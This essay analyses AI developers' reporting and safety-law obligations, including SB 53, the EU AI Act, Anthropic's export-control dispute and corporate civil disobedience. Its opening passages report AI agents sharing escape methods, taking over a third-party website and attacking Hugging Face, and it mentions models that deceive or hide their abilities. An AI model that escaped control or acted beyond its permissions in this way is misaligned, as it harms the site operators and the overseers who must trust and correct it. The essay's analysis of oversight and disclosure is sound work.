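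The company explained, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question." It uses "misalignment" to mean models acting against what people intended. It had already described similar behaviour in its published safety documents, and it pointed out that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. It promised to publish a framework for doing so and said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in smaller ways.

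This defence has some merit, because OpenAI hadn't invented the label after the event and a strange test result often is a research finding. But the label also determined who heard about it. The moderator was deleting pages in June, and researchers read a safety document months later. A timely warning that agents were swapping escape methods would also have reached other companies before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

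If thousands of a rival's agents had taken over one of OpenAI's public websites and reposted whatever its staff deleted, OpenAI would surely have called that an incident. An event can be both a research finding and an incident. A developer can fairly call its agents' behaviour only a research finding while it stays inside the developer's own systems, but not once it has filled up someone else's website.

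After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, also wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that the company refused to answer. Refusing breaks no reporting law, but by then OpenAI must have known that people outside the company were interested in such cases.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI-monitoring nonprofit the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws wouldn't cover the wiki. He is probably right about SB 53, because it defines an incident so narrowly.

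In Europe the answer is less clear. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials were "looking into it", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box", but wouldn't say when this one had arrived. The date matters because a 15-day deadline, if one applied and ran from the visits on June 21, would have expired on July 6. But TNW notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm, and that an event without harm doesn't fit neatly under any of the deadlines. Nobody has explained whether the models involved were on the European market. The Commission had announced no enforcement step when it confirmed the report, and has made no public finding on the wiki since.

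Google faced a smaller dispute about a label in February 2026. Its safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that Google said the underlying model was the same and relied on the earlier evaluations. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google may have an innocent explanation, but a 53-point rise is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance.

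### Rules that OpenAI wrote for itself

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI denies it, and by early December 2026 no authority had announced a finding on either accusation.

The first case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

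OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly introduced these safeguards, this time for models it used internally.

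OpenAI's reading has some logic to it, since a model that is good at hacking is probably more dangerous if it can also work alone for days. But the fair notice argument does little to help OpenAI, because fair notice protects people from unclear rules that somebody else wrote, and OpenAI wrote this rule itself. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. OpenAI could also have changed the sentence before the release, as SB 53 allows.

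The second accusation came in September. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document for legal purposes. Forlini reports that it commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three for each. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

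OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Although the published report is missing a section, OpenAI may have done the assessment and assigned tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments as well as follow their frameworks. Readers could fairly expect to learn how OpenAI rated Astra for loss of control, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

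Anthropic also keeps two documents, one to satisfy SB 53 and one that is voluntary. Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, writes that Anthropic published the first, its Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company dropped that policy's central promise, to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

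SB 53 doesn't forbid this, and a careful lawyer would probably recommend it, since a company can be fined for breaking a promise in the legal document but not one in the voluntary policy. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner legal document would probably find that it complied. Gallagher thinks someone other than the companies should write the standards, as an independent board does for American accounting. She also quotes Dean Ball, who argues on the other side that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good standards.

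Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it would make every company spell out how it evaluates and reduces risk. Anthropic would serve that purpose better by putting the commitments it means to keep into the document that the state can enforce. Fear of the penalty is a weak reason to leave them out, because a $1 million fine is too small to stop a large developer from breaking a promise, and so too small to deter it from making one.

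## When a developer may contest or refuse a legal demand

A developer that objects to a law has several options besides quietly obeying it or breaking it. The table starts with those closest to obedience.

| Response | Does it break the law? | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask legislators to change the law | No | Honest arguments |
| Comply and sue | No | A legal claim made in good faith |
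| Leave the jurisdiction | No | A real departure, and a warning to anyone the company has already put at risk |
| Decline a voluntary code | No | Another way of meeting the binding law behind the code |
| Refuse openly | Yes, unless a court finds the demand invalid | A serious wrong to other people that no lawful step would prevent in time |
| Refuse and hide it | Yes, with the same exception | The same, and a danger to other people if the refusal became known |

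A company that challenges a law in court can sometimes get enforcement paused. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a state law on algorithmic discrimination. The state's Attorney General agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A developer that thinks a reporting law is invalid could ask for the same arrangement, which would also let officials know which reports not to expect.

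Leaving a jurisdiction can also be an honourable choice. In 2010 Google decided to stop censoring its search results in mainland China, so it redirected users there to its Hong Kong site and gave up most of a very large market. A developer could likewise stop operating in New York because it disliked the state's disclosure rules, but it would still have a duty to warn any New York company whose network its model had already entered.

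### Meta and the European code

Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when it appeared in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta broke no law by declining to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because signing is only one way to show compliance. The AI Act still binds Meta when it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. In its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects companies that don't sign to explain how else they comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. That seems fair, since officials know less about how these companies comply.

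How much freedom Meta gained depends on the rule. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, while the Act requires only a report "without undue delay". Meta could report a complicated breach on the sixth day without breaking a promise, and probably without breaking the law, but it would struggle to defend a six-week delay under the Act.

It is better for a company to refuse to make a promise than to make one it doesn't intend to keep. Meta's refusal was at least public, so officials could plan around it.

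### Rawls's conditions for breaking the law

John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or policy. The person disobeying gives fair notice and accepts the legal consequences, which shows respect for the legal system as a whole. *Civil disobedience* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, calls this about as narrow a definition as one could find.

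Rawls set further conditions for such an act to be justified in a nearly just society. It must oppose a serious injustice, which for him mostly meant a violation of basic liberties or of equal opportunity. TheCollector's *John Rawls & Civil Disobedience* explains that personal or group interest isn't enough. The act must also be a last resort, meaning that normal appeals to the majority have failed. Rawls didn't require people to exhaust every legal means, because they can always repeat a failed appeal.

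He treated conscientious refusal separately. A pacifist may refuse a call-up order because she thinks it would be wrong to fight, even if she has no hope of changing anyone's mind. A company ordered to hand over its users' names may be in a similar position.

Critics think the definition is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* asks why lawbreakers should have to warn the authorities, who may then stop them. Ostas (2010), in *Civil Disobedience in a Business Context*, defines civil disobedience more broadly, as any deliberate violation of law for reasons of conscience and moral principle. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who secretly led enslaved people to freedom. If she had given fair notice, slaveholders would have recaptured them. Secrecy can therefore be justified when it protects people harmed by an unjust law.

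### Whether a company can meet the conditions

Ripken (2024) argues in *Corporate Civil Disobedience* that a company can serve the purpose of civil disobedience about as well as a person can, and that a democracy benefits from dissenting organisations. The writer Charles Murray went much further and urged American companies to break laws they consider "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* replied that he had misunderstood civil disobedience.

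Corporate law supports the critics. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) explains that the law expects companies to seek legal change through lawful democratic processes. The paper also finds that directors' legal duties to their company are a poor tool for policing disobedience, so outsiders can't count on shareholders' lawsuits to stop it.

Among Pollman's examples, the owners of licensed marijuana shops could at least say that they had broken the law openly, but Uber's managers couldn't. The shops opened on ordinary streets in states that allowed them, while federal law still banned the drug. Uber used software called Greyball to show some city officials a fake version of its app, so that the officials couldn't catch its drivers.

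Profit makes a company's motives hard to trust. A developer that refuses to file a report saves staff time and avoids bad publicity, so outsiders can't tell whether its managers acted from conscience. The refusal may still be right, just as a newspaper may be right to print leaked documents even if they help it sell more copies. One useful test of motive is whether the company would refuse even if refusing cost it money. If refusing would save it $20 million, it could give that money away, and people would have much better reason to believe it acted from conscience.

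Accepting the penalty is also weaker evidence of sincerity when a company does it. Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail because he wouldn't pay a tax that he thought supported slavery and an unjust war. A company can't go to jail, and a large developer would hardly notice California's maximum fine of $1 million. An executive who signed the refusal and risked her own liberty would be more convincing.

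Frontier developers also usually have remedies other than breaking the law. Unlike most protesters, they can hire a law firm or get a meeting with a governor, so they will find it harder to show that lawbreaking is a last resort, unless a demand leaves them no time to contest it.

Corporate civil disobedience is still possible. But a duty to file a form rarely threatens anyone's basic liberties, so a company will usually have a good case for disobeying only when it is protecting someone else.

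### Users' names and incident reports

Suppose Alder, the company whose model obtained a hospital's password, receives two demands that its managers would rather refuse. A foreign government's security police want the names of everyone who asked Alder's chatbot about joining a peaceful but banned protest. California wants a report on the hospital incident, which we assume the law clearly requires.

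If Alder hands over the names, its users may go to prison. Something like this happened after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's email account in 2004. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for sending abroad instructions that the government had given to the press. Yahoo said in its defence that it had to follow local law.

Alder can refuse this demand publicly without naming any user, but it would probably lose business in that country as a result. If an announcement would endanger its local staff, it has a good reason to stay quiet until they are safe.

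A refusal to report the hospital incident would protect mainly Alder, and only if nobody knew about the refusal. Announcing "We had an incident and won't describe it" would reveal what the managers wanted to hide and quickly prompt questions from reporters. Unlike Tubman's secrecy, Alder's would protect no victim.

If the incident report contains patients' names or describes an unfixed flaw, Alder should send it without those details, say what it left out, and arrange a safer way to deliver anything officials need. Alder also shouldn't refuse every demand for user data. If a judge issues a warrant for one user's messages because he appears to be planning a murder, a general concern for privacy doesn't justify refusing.

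### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to the models, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply.

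Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too. A senior official told reporters that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government didn't publish the letter, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

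The legal basis was also unclear at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one this broad. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

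Anthropic had good reason to obey even if it thought the order unlawful, because emergency orders would be useless if each company obeyed only the ones it agreed with. American courts take a strict view of people who ignore a judge's order because they think it invalid, though that rule didn't apply to Lutnick's letter, which wasn't a court order. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Martin Luther King and other ministers who had marched in defiance of an injunction without first asking a court to lift it.

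Anthropic also couldn't know everything the government knew. A company can restore access after a mistaken order, but it can't undo a cyberattack. Suppose the suspension would cost the company and its customers $500 million, while a real flaw would let someone do $20 billion of damage. Obeying then has the lower expected cost if the chance that officials are right is above 2.5%.

But a company that receives a secret and doubtful order doesn't owe the government silence or agreement. Anthropic complied under protest, telling customers why and publicly disputing the reasons for the order. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

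About two weeks after the letter, the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Negotiation probably ended the dispute faster than a lawsuit would have, but no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

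### A proper procedure for emergency orders

Bullock thinks the episode showed that Congress needs to legislate, whether or not officials were right about the danger, because the government improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure for such orders, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

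Under the bill text from Representative Trahan's office, courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore last more than twice as long as the June suspension before a judge considered the evidence. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison.

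The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. For example, they could use export controls again, saying they feared the model would reach a hostile country.

Even so, the procedure would leave a developer with fewer reasonable grounds for complaint. Anthropic could say in June that it had received neither written evidence nor a hearing. A company that received both and lost would have a much weaker case for defying the order.

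### When federal and state rules conflict

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly displace state rules in a statute. Courts can also find that a statute does so by implication, for instance because nobody could obey both laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, because such an order mainly instructs federal officials.

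President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Before a state law stops applying, the Commerce Department must refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must grant an injunction, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

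The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April, apparently its first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the order. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) advised employers to prepare for the law as though it would take effect on time. That was sensible advice, although Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already preempts parts of laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

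| Measure | What it would displace | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | Nothing by itself | In force; no court has yet ruled against a state AI law in a case the task force brought or joined |
| Great American AI Act | State laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | A discussion draft from June 2026, which led to the FRONTIER Act |
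| FRONTIER Act | "New substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | In committee since July; its sponsors are rewriting the preemption clause |

Congress has been wary of broad preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Great American AI Act was narrower, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock thought replacing the three states' frontier laws with equivalent federal ones would be a reasonable compromise, but he doubted that courts would read the draft that narrowly.

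The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower still. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new" obligations, but it doesn't specify what they must be newer than. A lawyer could argue that the duties in California's SB 53 weren't new, since they began in January 2026, but according to the summary from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at that law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. If this wording became law, a careful developer would keep filing in California until a court settled the question.

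In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stay in force. Someone would have to decide which laws those are, and a state law could be stricter than the federal one in some ways and weaker in others. For example, a state might require reports within 48 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses.

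For now, the three state laws bind developers as their terms take effect. A company can report the same facts to California and the federal government, so it seldom has to choose which one to obey. If it stops filing because it expects a state law to be invalidated, officials may assume that nothing has happened. It can pay a disputed fee under protest and sue for a refund, but it has no way to undo the delay if it sends a warning late.

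### Laws made abroad

Developers have good reasons to comply with reporting and safety laws in the foreign markets where they do business, even though they had no say in making those laws. A French developer that sells its models in California, for example, chose to do business there, can injure people there, and competes with local companies that have to follow the same rules under SB 53. The same reasons apply to an American developer that does business in the EU under the AI Act.

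A developer's reasons to obey a law weaken as its demands become less connected to the people the law is meant to protect. If a developer plans to sell a model in Europe, European officials have a fair claim to know about its training run in Texas. But a government has no fair claim to reports on the private messages of users in other countries. A developer can challenge such a demand or leave that market, and can refuse if obeying would put those users in danger.

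Sometimes a developer cannot obey two governments at once. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, including by asking a company for access. If the American export controls from June had still been in force, European officials might have demanded to test a model that no foreigner could use without a licence. Anthropic could have applied for a licence on their behalf, told both governments about the conflict, and offered the Commission any information that American law let it share. If that had failed, the safest choice would have been to keep the model off the European market.

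### Conditions for a justified refusal

A developer is justified in refusing a valid legal demand, or one that no court has yet set aside, if it meets five conditions:

1. Obeying would seriously wrong other people, and wouldn't merely cost the company money or embarrassment.
2. The company has tried lawful remedies, or has no time to try them.
3. It refuses only the harmful part of the demand.
4. It refuses openly, unless openness would endanger the people it is protecting.
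5. It accepts the penalty and keeps no profit from the refusal.

An order to act can meet all five conditions. Suppose a government orders a developer to remove a model's safeguards within a day so that police can use it to identify peaceful demonstrators. The company can refuse publicly, keep obeying every other law and turn down any payment for the work. The government then knows exactly what the company has refused to do and can ask a judge to enforce the order, while the demonstrators stay safe in the meantime.

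A refusal to report usually fails the first condition, because telling a public authority about a danger seldom wrongs anyone. If part of a report would do harm, the company can omit that part and send the rest. Refusing openly reveals much of what the company wants to keep secret, but if it hides the refusal, officials have nothing to take to a judge. Meanwhile, the people at risk remain in danger until the company reports.

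There could be exceptions. A government that has attacked foreign hospitals might demand a full description of an unpatched flaw in hospital software. A developer would be right to withhold the description, but should still tell the hospitals and the company that makes the software about the flaw.
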